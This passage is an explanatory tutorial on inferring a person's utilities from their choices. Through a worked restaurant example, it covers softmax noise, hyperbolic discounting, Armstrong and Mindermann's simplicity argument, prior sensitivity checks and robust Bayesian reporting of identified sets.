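The main exception is data from perfect rankings. Suppose Bob always ranks Veg above Noodle and Noodle above going home hungry, and all the distances are equal. Veg is open half the time. If the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 0, he should go to Noodle, since the trip to Veg is worth only 1.5 on average. If they are worth 5, 2 and 0, he should try Veg, which is worth 2.5 on average. Both sets of values give the same ranking, so the ranking alone can't determine where he should go. Choices between gambles could, because they show how much risk Bob would accept to get a salad.

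A decision can also need a quantity that the plan didn't. The friend needs only the sign of Δ to choose between Veg and donuts at equal distances, but needs Δ in steps to decide whether calling Bob is worth nine steps of his walking. And if Bob's colleague Ann goes to the donut shop 73% of the time, the friend might want to know whether Ann or Bob would lose more from giving way at a shared lunch. The friend can't infer this from their choices, because although α × Δ is about 1 in size for each of them, nothing in the data puts their utilities on the same scale.

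An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose again that Veg is open half the time and that Bob finds out only when he arrives. He might value an open Veg at 3 and a closed one at 0, or an open one at −1 and a closed one at 4. Both tables average 1.5, so they produce the same choices. If Veg then starts to open every day, the trip is worth 3 under the first table and −1 under the second. We can rule out the second table here by common sense, but that is prior knowledge rather than evidence from Bob's choices.

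Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on where a move leads, a reward function can fit all the choices in the old environment and still imply any average rewards at all for moves whose chances of leading to each outcome have changed. They note that the result depends on this formulation. If each move has a single utility wherever it leads, this particular ambiguity disappears.

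Economists face this problem more often than engineers because they often estimate preferences to predict the effect of a change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied little, so the researchers couldn't learn the effect of a lower one directly from past data. They estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how people would buy and trade cars under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could raise total revenue from cars, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off. Such a forecast applies the estimated utilities to prices that buyers haven't faced, so it depends on the model's normalisations and assumptions in a way that a forecast of next month's sales under the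 old tax might not.

### Baselines

So far we have assumed that Bob would choose at random if he had no preferences. He may instead have a habit, or some other default, that he adjusts when he learns something new. A common model of this multiplies the default by the softmax term:

P(option) ∝ default probability × exp(α × utility of the option)

The ordinary softmax rule is the special case in which every option has the same default probability. If Bob goes to Veg 73% of the time by default, his 73 visits in 100 are consistent with a Δ of 0. An observer who doesn't know the default can't separate his preference from his habit.

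In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) makes the strong assumption that the change from the default to the new choice probabilities is exactly a Bayesian update within a single probability model. The change then determines how the new information affects the options relative to one another in that situation. It doesn't determine how good the situation is overall, because each situation has its own baseline, and adding a constant to the value of every option changes nothing the observer can see.

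Suppose Bob's default is to visit Veg and the donut shop equally often, and on hot days he goes to Veg 73% of the time. With α = 1, and ignoring anything that happens after lunch, the heat has raised Veg's utility by about 1 relative to the donut shop's. He might enjoy salad more when it is hot, enjoy donuts less, or enjoy both less, with a larger drop for donuts. His choices of restaurant don't show which of these is true. A friend choosing a restaurant for a hot day needs only the difference, but a friend choosing between a hot day and a cool one for the birthday lunch needs to know how the heat affects Bob's enjoyment of each restaurant.

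## When the agent's beliefs and biases are also unknown

Bob's choices can differ from his preferences for reasons other than habit. He may be wrong about which restaurants are open, or he may make the same mistake every day. Softmax noise describes neither case well, because it treats mistakes as random and makes those that lose a lot of utility rare. The observer can instead infer Bob's beliefs and biases along with his utilities.

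### What Bob thinks is open

Suppose Bob leaves work, walks up to Noodle, sees that it is closed, and carries on to Veg. This takes him 9 steps, while the direct route to Veg takes 7. Let N be his utility for noodles and b the probability he gave, when he set out, to Noodle being open. The rest of his table is the original one, so going straight to Veg is worth 3 − 0.7 = 2.3. Trying Noodle first gives him N − 0.5 if it is open and 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 if it is closed. If he makes no mistakes, he takes the detour only if

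b × (N − 0.5) + (1 − b) × 2.1 > 2.3

which simplifies to N > 2.6 + 0.2/b. If Bob was 90% sure that Noodle was open, N must be above 2.8, so he might still like salad slightly more. If he thought the chance was only 10%, N must be above 4.6, and he likes noodles far more than salad. If he knew that Noodle was closed, no value of N explains the detour, and the observer has to look for another reason. An observer who doesn't know b therefore can't read N off the walk, but does learn which combinations of the two are possible.

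### Preferences that reverse along the way

Another reason for a detour is temptation. Psychologists and economists often model it with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of a future outcome by 1 + k × delay, where the discount rate k sets how steeply the value falls. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. If k is 1 per day and utility equals dollars, the immediate choice is between 100 and 110/2 = 55, while the distant one is between 100/31 ≈ 3.2 and 110/32 ≈ 3.4. When the 30th day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. Exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor for each day of delay, never causes such a reversal, because the ratio between the two discounted values stays the same as the payment dates approach.

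To let temptation into the restaurant problem, Evans and colleagues give each restaurant two utilities. The agent receives an immediate one on arrival and a delayed one a step later. Suppose a donut gives Bob 10 and then −10, while a salad gives him −10 and then 20. His k is 1 per step, and we ignore the time cost. The direct route to Veg passes the door of Donut North after four steps, with Veg three steps farther on. If we also ignore the step through the door, the delays from Bob's starting point are 7 for Veg and 4 for Donut North:

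Veg: −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97

Donut: 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33

Bob therefore sets out for Veg, but the comparison changes as he walks:

| Steps to the donut door | Veg | Donut | Veg minus Donut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.33 | +0.64 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.50 | +0.57 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.83 | +0.36 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 5.00 | −3.50 |

Bob's route depends on whether he predicts this. A naive discounter assumes that his preferences will stay the same, so he takes the direct route and eats donuts at Donut North. An unbiased Bob who wanted donuts would have gone to Donut South, which is closer. A sophisticated discounter predicts that he will give in when he reaches Donut North. He takes the 9-step route that avoids it because, at the start, he values the salad at its end at −10/10 + 20/11 = 0.82 and the donut he would otherwise eat at only 0.33.

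In the formula for expected utility, both kinds of agent discount each move by its delay d:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict the next move, a′. The naive agent assumes he will choose it as he would now, with a delay of d + 1. The sophisticated agent predicts it with a delay of 0, the delay both agents use when they actually move.

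### Which difference to report

The utility difference Δ now has several possible meanings. Bob's total utility is 10 for Veg and 0 for Donut, so the total difference is +10. The momentary difference is +0.64 when he leaves work and −3.5 at the donut door, although his utilities and k stay the same.

A friend booking a birthday lunch who cares how Bob feels both during and after the meal needs the total. The owner of Donut North, who wants to know whether Bob will come in, needs the momentary difference at the door. If a report gave Δ as +10 without defining it, the owner would expect Bob not to come in. Evans and colleagues call the total Bob's real preference. That is a reasonable convention for someone who wants to help him, but his choices show only that his view changes, and we can't infer from them which view should take priority.

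If Bob doesn't discount, his choices can reveal only the sum of each restaurant's two utilities, since every visit brings both. A donut that gives 10 and then −10 produces the same behaviour as one that gives 0 twice. Discounting makes the two utilities distinguishable because their relative weights change with distance. With k = 1, the weights on a donut's two utilities are 1 and 1/2 at the door but 1/5 and 1/6 from four steps away, so choices from several distances provide evidence about each utility.

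### Inferring everything from a few walks

The 2016 study's model has five kinds of unknown: the agent's utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), k, and α. Evans and colleagues gave each an independent uniform prior over a limited range. They divided the continuous ones into a grid and computed the joint posterior exactly by enumeration, as with Bob's 16 tables.

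They first gave the model the naive walk, in which an agent who knows the streets heads towards Veg and then turns into the farther donut shop. The model inferred that the agent was either very noisy or naive. If it was naive, its utility for Veg had to be higher than its utility for Donut, or it wouldn't have set out towards Veg, but not much higher, or it would have resisted the donuts.

The long route to Veg has more explanations. The agent may be a sophisticated discounter avoiding the donut shop, it may be noisy, or, if Noodle is closed, it may have gone to Noodle first by mistake. The avoidance explanation works best when the utility of Veg is neither too low nor too high given k, because an agent with a low utility for Veg would go straight to the donuts and one with a very high utility could safely walk past them. The mistake explanation requires both a high utility for noodles and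 a belief that Noodle was open. Without that belief, the utility of noodles doesn't affect how well the model explains the walk.

Evans and colleagues then combined three walks by one agent, two ending at a donut shop and one at Veg by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred Veg. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the walk to Veg only as noise, which also made its predictions of future choices vague. In the 16-table example, two choices of Donut and one of Veg at equal distances would lower the probability that Veg has the higher utility to 0.14. The probability is higher for the three walks because one took the long route, which an agent who simply preferred donuts would have no reason to take.

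Still, 0.59 is close to one half, and it depends on the prior. It rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise. Their model favours Veg because avoiding temptation explains the detour better than carelessness does, so an observer who expects a lot of carelessness should be less confident that the agent prefers Veg.

### Comparing the model with human judges

People make inferences like these every day, so Evans and colleagues tested whether their model's conclusions matched those of human judges. In their first experiment, 120 people saw either the naive walk or the long route. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen it choose Veg twice. They then rated the plausibility, from 1 to 3, of the four explanations that people had written most often in a pilot study. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for the naive walk,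 and avoiding temptation got the highest for the long route. Alternatives such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks got lower ratings.

This design made temptation easy to infer because it ruled out false beliefs and provided evidence that the agent liked Veg. The second experiment did neither. The two donut shops could differ in quality, and Noodle was closed on the long route. Of the 71 participants, 31 explained the naive walk in their own words and the other 40 explained the long route. One person wrote that the agent "did not know there was a closer location." Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into categories and matched them to properties of the model, such as a probability above 0.85 that the agent thought Noodle was open.

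A property's score is the probability of the observed walk, averaged over all agents with that property. The model's three leading explanations for each walk were the same as the participants', and both rankings put false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. Temptation scores lower because naive and sophisticated agents take these walks only within a narrow range of utilities, so most of them would have walked somewhere else.

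In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and judged which restaurant the agent preferred. Of these, 27 (54%) answered Veg, close to the model's probability of 0.59. However, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. A share of people also isn't directly comparable to a probability, since 100% would have answered Veg if everyone thought it slightly more likely and answered accordingly. The experiment counts against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever an agent chooses most often, because about half of the participants named the other restaurant.

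Agreement with human judges doesn't prove that an inference is correct, because people could make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues themselves called for other ways to evaluate such methods.

### The last-minute worker

The online book's chapter on joint inference, which StampyAI reproduces, gives an example where ignoring a bias leads to a bad forecast. A person has ten days to do an unpleasant task. Doing the work lowers their utility by 1, and finishing it brings a reward one day later. Each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1.

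A person who doesn't discount should do the work on the first day if the reward exceeds 1, and otherwise never. A naive discounter can put it off until the deadline. Suppose the reward is 4 and k is 2 per day. On the first day, the person compares two plans:

work today: −1 + 4/3 = 0.33

work tomorrow: −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45

Each day, the person prefers to do the work tomorrow. After eight days of waiting, the reward has fallen to 3.2 and there is no later day left to do it. Doing the work now is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, which is slightly better than not doing it at all, so the person does it.

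The book compares two observers who watch the person wait. One assumes no discounting, while the other allows k to be 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Both are uncertain about the reward and α. With two days left, the observer who assumes no discounting is almost sure that the reward is too small to justify the work, and gives a probability of 0.005 that the person will do the task at the last minute. The observer who allows for discounting gives a probability of only about 0.2, because the person may be an unbiased agent who doesn't care about the task, or may discount so steeply that the reward never seems worth the effort.

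Then the person does the work. The first observer revises almost every estimate, and now infers that the reward is much larger than the cost and that the person is extremely noisy, because they passed up a good option day after day. The second observer also raises the estimate of the reward but hardly changes the estimate of the noise. The two would now give very different advice. The second observer has the correct k and can infer that an earlier deadline would help. The first observer's wrong α affects every later inference about this person.

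A short planning horizon can mislead an observer in a similar way. In another of the book's examples, someone picks chocolate over an unknown prize, which they think has a 30% chance of being champagne worth 20 and is otherwise nothing. The prize is the same every time. If the person looks only one choice ahead, they pick chocolate whenever it is worth more than 0.3 × 20 = 6. If they plan for ten choices, they pick chocolate first only if it is worth more than about 16.2, because if the prize turns out to be champagne, they can have it all ten times. An observer who wrongly assumes that the person plans ahead can therefore greatly overestimate how much they like chocolate.

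### When choices can reveal a discount rate

These models add k to the unknowns, and one walk usually isn't enough to determine it. With the utilities above, a naive Bob who makes no mistakes ends up at Donut North for every k above about 0.43. The momentary difference at the door is −0.7 if k is 0.5 and −8.9 if k is 10, yet he takes the same steps. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) reports a similar pattern for simulated people on a grid. Discount rates of 2 or more produced the time-inconsistent path, and rates of 0.5 or less produced the direct one.

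More data of the same kind may not help. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study a simpler form of discounting that economists often use, in which the present has a weight of 1, the next period βδ, the one after that βδ², and so on. A β below 1 represents a bias towards the present. They prove that, once one option's utility is fixed at 0, every pair of β and δ has exactly one set of utilities that reproduces the observed choice probabilities. Even with unlimited data, the observer then can't tell whether the agent is biased without adding an assumption about the utilities.

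They consider an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some option has the same immediate utility in two situations that differ in their later consequences. For example, suppose Bob plays football on Friday afternoons. A donut tastes the same as on other days, but suppose we also know that it lowers his utility in the next period by 2 more. If α is 1 and the log odds of his choosing a donut are 1 lower on Fridays, he gives the next period half the weight of the present, so βδ = 0.5.

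That still leaves open whether β is 0.5 and δ is 1, or β is 1 and δ is 0.5. Only the second pair is free of present bias. The weight on the period after next is 0.5 under the first pair and 0.25 under the second, so the observer needs data on at least three periods to distinguish them. Abbring and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, two exclusion restrictions leave only a finite number of pairs that fit the data.

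In practice, the estimates of β and δ are still poor. The two have nearly interchangeable effects on the choices, so their product βδ can be estimated precisely even when neither can be on its own. The proof assumes sophisticated agents and doesn't readily extend to naive ones.

Abbring and colleagues conclude that researchers should look more directly for preference reversals, or for people who pay to restrict their own future options. If Bob buys a non-refundable salad in the morning at no discount, he probably expects to be tempted later. If he doesn't buy one, that is weaker evidence that he won't be tempted, because he may be naive about the temptation and see no need to pay in advance.

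If an observer measures k separately, perhaps with questions about money, it is safer to use the measurement only to shape the prior on k than to treat k as known. Konstantinidis (2023) found that discounting parameters estimated for the same person from different sets of choices generally had low correlations, and that many published estimates are likely to be unreliable.

### Why simplicity cannot separate preferences from biases

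So far the observer has known what kinds of bias to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

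Any reward function at all then fits the behaviour, because some planner turns it into exactly what the person does. The usual remedy for such an excess of explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Here are five explanations of Bob, all of which predict the same behaviour everywhere:

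| What Bob wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Good meals and short walks | Plans ahead, with ordinary human biases |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | Follows a fixed script |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | Takes the best move at each moment |
| To avoid exactly the moves he makes | Takes the worst move at each moment |
| Bad meals and long walks | Does the opposite of what the ordinary planner would do with these wants |

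The argument that simplicity can't pick out the ordinary explanation has three steps:

1. A program for any of these explanations becomes a program for Bob's behaviour if we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. The script, the wish to make each move and the wish to avoid each move can all be built from the behaviour with a few more instructions. They are therefore close to the shortest possible explanations.
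3. The explanation in which Bob wants bad meals is the ordinary one with two minus signs added, so it has nearly the same length.

The softmax model has a simple version of this sign ambiguity. A softmax Bob with α = 1 and Δ = 2 chooses with the same probabilities as one with α = −1 and Δ = −2, who tends to pick whatever is worse for him. We could infer the sign of Δ from Bob's choices earlier only because we assumed that α was positive. An observer who started by giving these two cases equal probability would still have a posterior mean of 0 for Δ, however many choices they saw.

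The result depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the ordinary explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Ordinary languages meet this condition. But explanations of "nearly the same length" can still differ greatly in probability, because a simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. A ten-bit difference would favour the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1, but those odds would reflect how the language encodes the explanations rather than any evidence about Bob.

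Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proof, that the ordinary explanation is much longer than the shortest ones, so that a simplicity prior would favour the strange explanations over it. Their reasons are that a full account of human bias contains a lot of detail (such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine), that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour. The conjecture could be false, because ordinary goals and biases may be the most compact way to describe what people do. But the ordinary explanation would then only tie with the other shortest ones, so a simplicity prior still wouldn't favour it.

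Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the argument largely still holds if the measure includes a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would rule out the script and the two explanations about single moves, but one could build new explanations that divide the complexity evenly. The requirement also wouldn't rule out the Bob who wants bad meals.

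### Adding the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preference inference is hopeless. They argue that because people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. Bob's utility table already contains some. It gives utility to meals and steps but not to particular moves, which excludes the explanations in which Bob wants or avoids each move. The softmax rule with a positive α excludes the reversed Bob. It also excludes the scripted Bob, because a softmax agent with no preferences would choose at random.

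Partial knowledge of a person's biases can be enough to infer their preferences. If the observer assumes that Bob chooses well when both meals are a month away, his advance bookings show which restaurant he prefers, and his choices at the door then show how strongly temptation affects him. Evans and colleagues make a stronger assumption, allowing only for noise, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Such a list is unlikely to be complete. *What are biases anyway multiple type signatures*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, points out that "bias" can refer to very different kinds of object. For instance, a discount rate is a number while a false belief is a probability distribution, so a model can't cover every bias by adding another parameter like k.

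An observer could also use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, who calls a bet. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has better cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. The observer could tell which one she has by reading her decision procedure if it had a step that estimates the chance of winning from the cards. The observer would still have to assume that this step means what it appears to mean, which is harder to establish for a brain than for a labelled program. Asking Alice instead would require assuming that she answers accurately.

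The observer could learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019), using a neural network as the planner. In one version, the network first trains on tasks where the rewards are known. In another, it starts out close to rational and then adapts to the person's behaviour. Both versions add an assumption about the planner, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who call an early draft a promising first try. The results were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and that loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning.

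Any of these assumptions may be false. Shah and colleagues cite a 2017 essay by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans for the point that a wrong model of a person's mistakes can lead to arbitrarily bad results. For example, the naive Bob passes Donut North every day and always goes in. An observer who leaves out discounting becomes more certain with every visit that Bob prefers donuts, although his total utility is 10 higher for Veg. If k were 10, the delayed benefit of a salad could be 380 instead of 20 and Bob would still stop for a donut. A friend who trusted the observer would then leave Bob 370 worse off with every booking.

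This observer's forecasts would be accurate, because Bob does go to Donut North every day. As Evans and colleagues warn, a model can predict behaviour well and still fail to identify what a person values. The error would appear only in a different kind of choice, for example if Bob had to book his lunch the day before.

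## Checking a reported difference and getting better data

An observer can predict choices accurately and still get the utility difference wrong. This happened to the observer who left out discounting, and it can happen even when the choice model is right. For example, Bob's 73 visits to Veg in 100 at equal distances fit both a Δ of 1 with α = 1 and a Δ of 10 with α = 0.1. If the observer predicted half the choices from the other half, the two explanations would still do equally well.

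A theorem set out in *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models* makes the point general. As before, let θ stand for what the choices identify and η for everything else. The probability of the data is

P(choices) = sum over θ of P(choices | θ) × P(θ)

The prior on η doesn't affect the probability of the choices. Two observers who agree about θ but not about η therefore give every possible set of choices the same probability, and no measure of fit can distinguish between them. To find out whether Δ is identified, the observer has to examine the posterior.

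### Plotting the posterior and comparing it with the prior

The easiest check is a scatter plot of the draws, with Veg on one axis and Donut on the other. If the choices identify only Δ, the points form a diagonal ridge. Its width shows the uncertainty about Δ, and its length shows the uncertainty about the common level. A plot of Δ against α may show a curved ridge instead, along which α × Δ is constant. This is a worse problem because the prior then determines which values of Δ along the curve are probable. A ridge that involves three or more unknowns may not show up in these plots, and a random walk that gets stuck at one end of a ridge produces a compact cloud that can be mistaken for a precise estimate.

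The next check compares the distribution of Δ before and after the choices. The observer can get the "before" distribution by running the same program with no data. It often looks different from the priors on the utilities. If Veg and Donut have independent uniform priors from 0 to 10, Δ has a triangular prior with its peak at 0, because many pairs of utilities give a difference near 0 but only one pair gives a difference of exactly 10. This prior puts 19% probability on Δ being between −1 and 1, compared with 10% for a uniform prior on Δ from −10 to 10. An observer who plots only the posterior might take a peak near 0 as evidence that Bob hardly cares which he gets, even though the prior already had that peak.

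*Simulation-based inference of developmental EEG maturation with the spectral graph model*, a study of brain activity, uses a number called posterior shrinkage for this comparison:

shrinkage = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

A value of 0 means that the variance hasn't changed, and a value near 1 means that the posterior is much narrower than the prior. After Bob's single visit to Veg in the 16-table example, the shrinkage of Δ is 0.32. All of this comes from learning which food he prefers, and the shrinkage of |Δ|, the size of the difference, is 0. An observer who wants to report how strongly Bob prefers salad should check the shrinkage of |Δ| separately.

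Shrinkage doesn't prove that a quantity is identified, as we saw earlier with Veg's own utility. *Information sensitivity functions to assess parameter information gain and identifiability* gives an example in which widening the prior on a related quantity reduced this kind of apparent information gain.

The Bob who makes no mistakes and walks six extra steps to Veg is a more extreme case. His walk shows only that Δ is above 0.6. With a uniform prior from −10 to 10, the shrinkage is 0.78 and the posterior mean is 5.3. With a uniform prior from −2 to 2, the shrinkage is 0.88 and the posterior mean is 1.3. High shrinkage here doesn't mean that the walk nearly determined Δ. It reflects how much of the prior the walk ruled out, and the shape of the posterior above 0.6 still comes from the prior.

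### Changing the prior

The direct way to find such a problem is to rerun the analysis with a different prior. In *Mechanistic models of humoral kinetics following COVID-19 vaccination*, the researchers widened their priors and checked, for each estimate, whether the 95% interval still included or still excluded zero, and whether each posterior's most probable value lay inside the other posterior's interval. They also checked that the wider priors were actually weaker, since a lognormal distribution with a small mean and a large standard deviation has a sharp spike.

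The inference from Bob's six-step walk can pass both tests even when a prediction based on it depends heavily on the prior. With the earlier normal prior, whose standard deviation was 1, the 90% interval ran from 0.6 to 1.9. Doubling the standard deviation raises the upper end to 3.5. Both intervals exclude zero, and the most probable value is 0.6 under both priors, but the probability that Bob would walk 25 extra steps for a salad rises from 2% to 28%. The observer should therefore compare the number the decision depends on across priors, as well as the general shape of the posterior.

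The prior on α needs the same treatment. In the 16-table example, we assumed that α was 1. One visit to Veg gives these results for other values:

| α | Probability that Veg is higher | Mean of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.14 |

A friend choosing between equally distant restaurants would pick salad in every row, so this decision doesn't depend on α. Reporting only the mean of 0.89 would hide a twofold range.

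If the answer changes with the prior, the observer may have too few choices. To find out, they can simulate ten times as many choices of the same kind and recompute the answer under both priors. If the two answers converge, more choices of that kind will help. Otherwise, the observer needs to see Bob make a different kind of choice.

### Reporting the whole range

Two or three extra runs show only a few of the answers that other priors would give. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, show how to compute the whole range. They keep a single prior for θ, because its influence fades as data accumulate. Data can never revise P(η | θ), so they allow every distribution for it that is consistent with the model.

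Bob's 73 visits in 100 identify α × Δ, which has a roughly normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.23 if its prior is fairly flat. If the observer assumes only that α lies between 0.5 and 2, each draw of α × Δ allows values of Δ from half the draw to twice the draw. Averaging the lower ends of these ranges gives the smallest possible posterior mean for Δ, and averaging the upper ends gives the largest.

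Probabilities also become ranges. The lower probability of a statement is the share of draws for which the statement is true of every allowed Δ. The upper probability is the share for which it is true of at least one.

| | α fixed at 1 | Any beliefs about α between 0.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of Δ | 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Probability that Δ is above 0 | Over 0.9999 | Over 0.9999 |
| Probability that Δ is above 1 | 0.50 | Almost 0 to 0.985 |
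| 90% interval | 0.62 to 1.38 | 0.31 to 2.76 |

Bob almost certainly prefers salad, whatever the observer believes about α. Whether Δ is above 1 depends almost entirely on those beliefs.

The interval in the last column is a robust credible region, which contains Δ with a probability of at least 90% under every allowed prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa use its width to measure how much an ordinary interval owes to the unrevisable part of the prior:

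1 − (width of ordinary interval / width of robust region) = 1 − 0.76/2.45 = 0.69

So fixing α at 1 made the interval 69% narrower, and none of that narrowing came from the data. They recommend reporting the robust results alongside the ordinary ones or in place of them. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the range of posterior means converges to the identified set as data accumulate, if the set has no gaps.

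They tried the method on a standard model of how an economy responds to monetary policy. Economists often identify such models by assuming only the signs of certain responses. With sign assumptions alone, the usual Bayesian results came largely from the part of the prior that the data cannot revise. All the 90% robust regions they reported contained zero, including those computed under stronger assumptions.

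The range still depends on the limits the observer sets. If α could be any positive number, the mean of Δ could be anything above 0. The method can also be too cautious, because it doesn't use partial knowledge, such as a belief that Bob is probably a careful chooser. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) proposes a compromise between using a single prior and allowing all priors.

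### Recovering utilities that are already known

The observer can also simulate choices by agents with known utilities and check whether the analysis recovers those utilities. Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, did this for tasks meant to measure how much people value rewards and mind effort and punishment. People rated items such as a chocolate cookie or a climb up five flights of stairs, chose between pairs of similar items, and accepted or declined trade-offs. The model has one hidden value for each item and one slope for each task. The slopes play the same role as α, so doubling every value and halving every slope leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

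Jaffré and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents and compared the true numbers with the estimates:

| Quantity | Correlation between true and estimated |
|---|---|
| Slope for ratings | 0.91 |
| Slope for accepting or declining | 0.57 |
| Slope for choices between pairs | 0.04 |
| Average value of a category of items | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Spread of values within a category | 0.42 to 0.46 |

When fitted to data from 72 real volunteers, the model matched their choices between pairs with a balanced accuracy of 96%, the best result for either kind of choice. Yet a researcher who looked only at the fit would have put the most trust in the slope for that task, which was the one the analysis couldn't recover.

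The last two rows matter for Δ because the difference between two items in the same category depends on how far apart their values are. The analysis recovered this spread much less well than the averages, and only modestly well even with the noise removed. An observer who plans to report Δ should therefore test how well the analysis recovers Δ itself.

A high correlation isn't enough either, because it would stay the same if every estimate were half the true value. For Bob, we could simulate one agent with a Δ of 1 and an α of 1, and another with a Δ of 10 and an α of 0.1. If both choose only between equally distant restaurants, the analysis will give them about the same Δ, and a plot of estimates against true values will show the error.

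Checking the estimates on simulated agents can't show that the observer's choice model is wrong if the agents follow that model, as they normally do. A harder test is to simulate agents who violate the model's assumptions, such as naive discounters, and compare the estimates with the agents' true utilities.

### Choosing a unit

Before reporting Δ, the observer has to fix whatever the choices leave open about its scale. With the utilities we gave Bob at the beginning (Donut 1, Noodle 2, Veg 3, a time cost of 0.1 per step and α = 1), the common conventions give the following:

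| Convention | Veg minus Donut | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fix α at 1 | 2 | At equal distances, Bob picks Veg with odds of exp(2), or 7.4 to 1 |
| Set Donut to 0 | 2, which is now Veg's entry | Veg's value compared with a donut, in a unit still to be chosen |
| Divide by the time cost | 20 steps | How much farther Bob would walk for a salad |
| Set the worst meal to 0 and the best to 1 | 1 | Share of the gap between the worst and best meals |

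Each convention lets something other than Bob's taste for salad change the reported number. If we fix α at 1 and Bob starts to choose twice as carefully, Δ doubles to 4, even though he likes both foods as much as before. If we set Donut to 0 and he starts to like donuts less, the entries for Veg and Noodle both rise, as if he liked salad and noodles more. If we measure in steps and rain doubles his time cost, Δ falls from 20 steps to 10.

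The last convention depends on which other options are on the list. Adding a restaurant that Bob hates, with a utility of −7, shrinks the gap between Veg and Donut from 1 to 0.2. So it suits comparisons within one fixed list of options but not between neighbourhoods.

For a friend booking lunch, steps are usually the best unit, because the friend can compare them with the inconvenience of a phone call or a longer route. The unit needs a condition, such as "on a dry day."

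### Dividing by a time cost near zero

Measuring the difference in steps can also make its mean infinite. Suppose the difference in food value is known to be 2, but the time cost per step is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The median of the ratio is 2/0.1 = 20 steps, but the mean is infinite because dividing by a time cost near zero gives a huge number of steps. If we rule out time costs below 0.001, the mean is about 53 steps. Lowering that limit to 0.0001 raises the mean to about 76, and each further division by ten adds about 23 steps.

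Economists meet this problem when they estimate willingness to pay, which they often compute by dividing the effect of a feature on utility by the effect of its price. Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, give a test for whether the mean exists. The probability density of the price effect has to fall to zero fast enough as the effect itself approaches zero. Many popular distributions fail:

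| Distribution of the size of the price effect | Mean of the ratio | Variance of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, starting at 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Normal, cut off at 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Triangular, starting at 0 | Finite | Infinite |
| Lognormal | Finite | Finite |
| Any that stays above a positive minimum | Finite | Finite |

Simulation may not reveal the problem, since any finite set of draws has a finite average. Daly and colleagues simulated the value of travel time with a uniform price effect, using ten million draws in each of ten runs. The means averaged about £60 an hour, although the true mean is infinite. The median was £6 in every run. With a normal price effect, the mean varied widely between runs until they censored the most extreme 1% of draws, after which it stayed close to £7.24. They warn that censoring only hides the problem, because the result then depends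 on how much the researcher chooses to censor.

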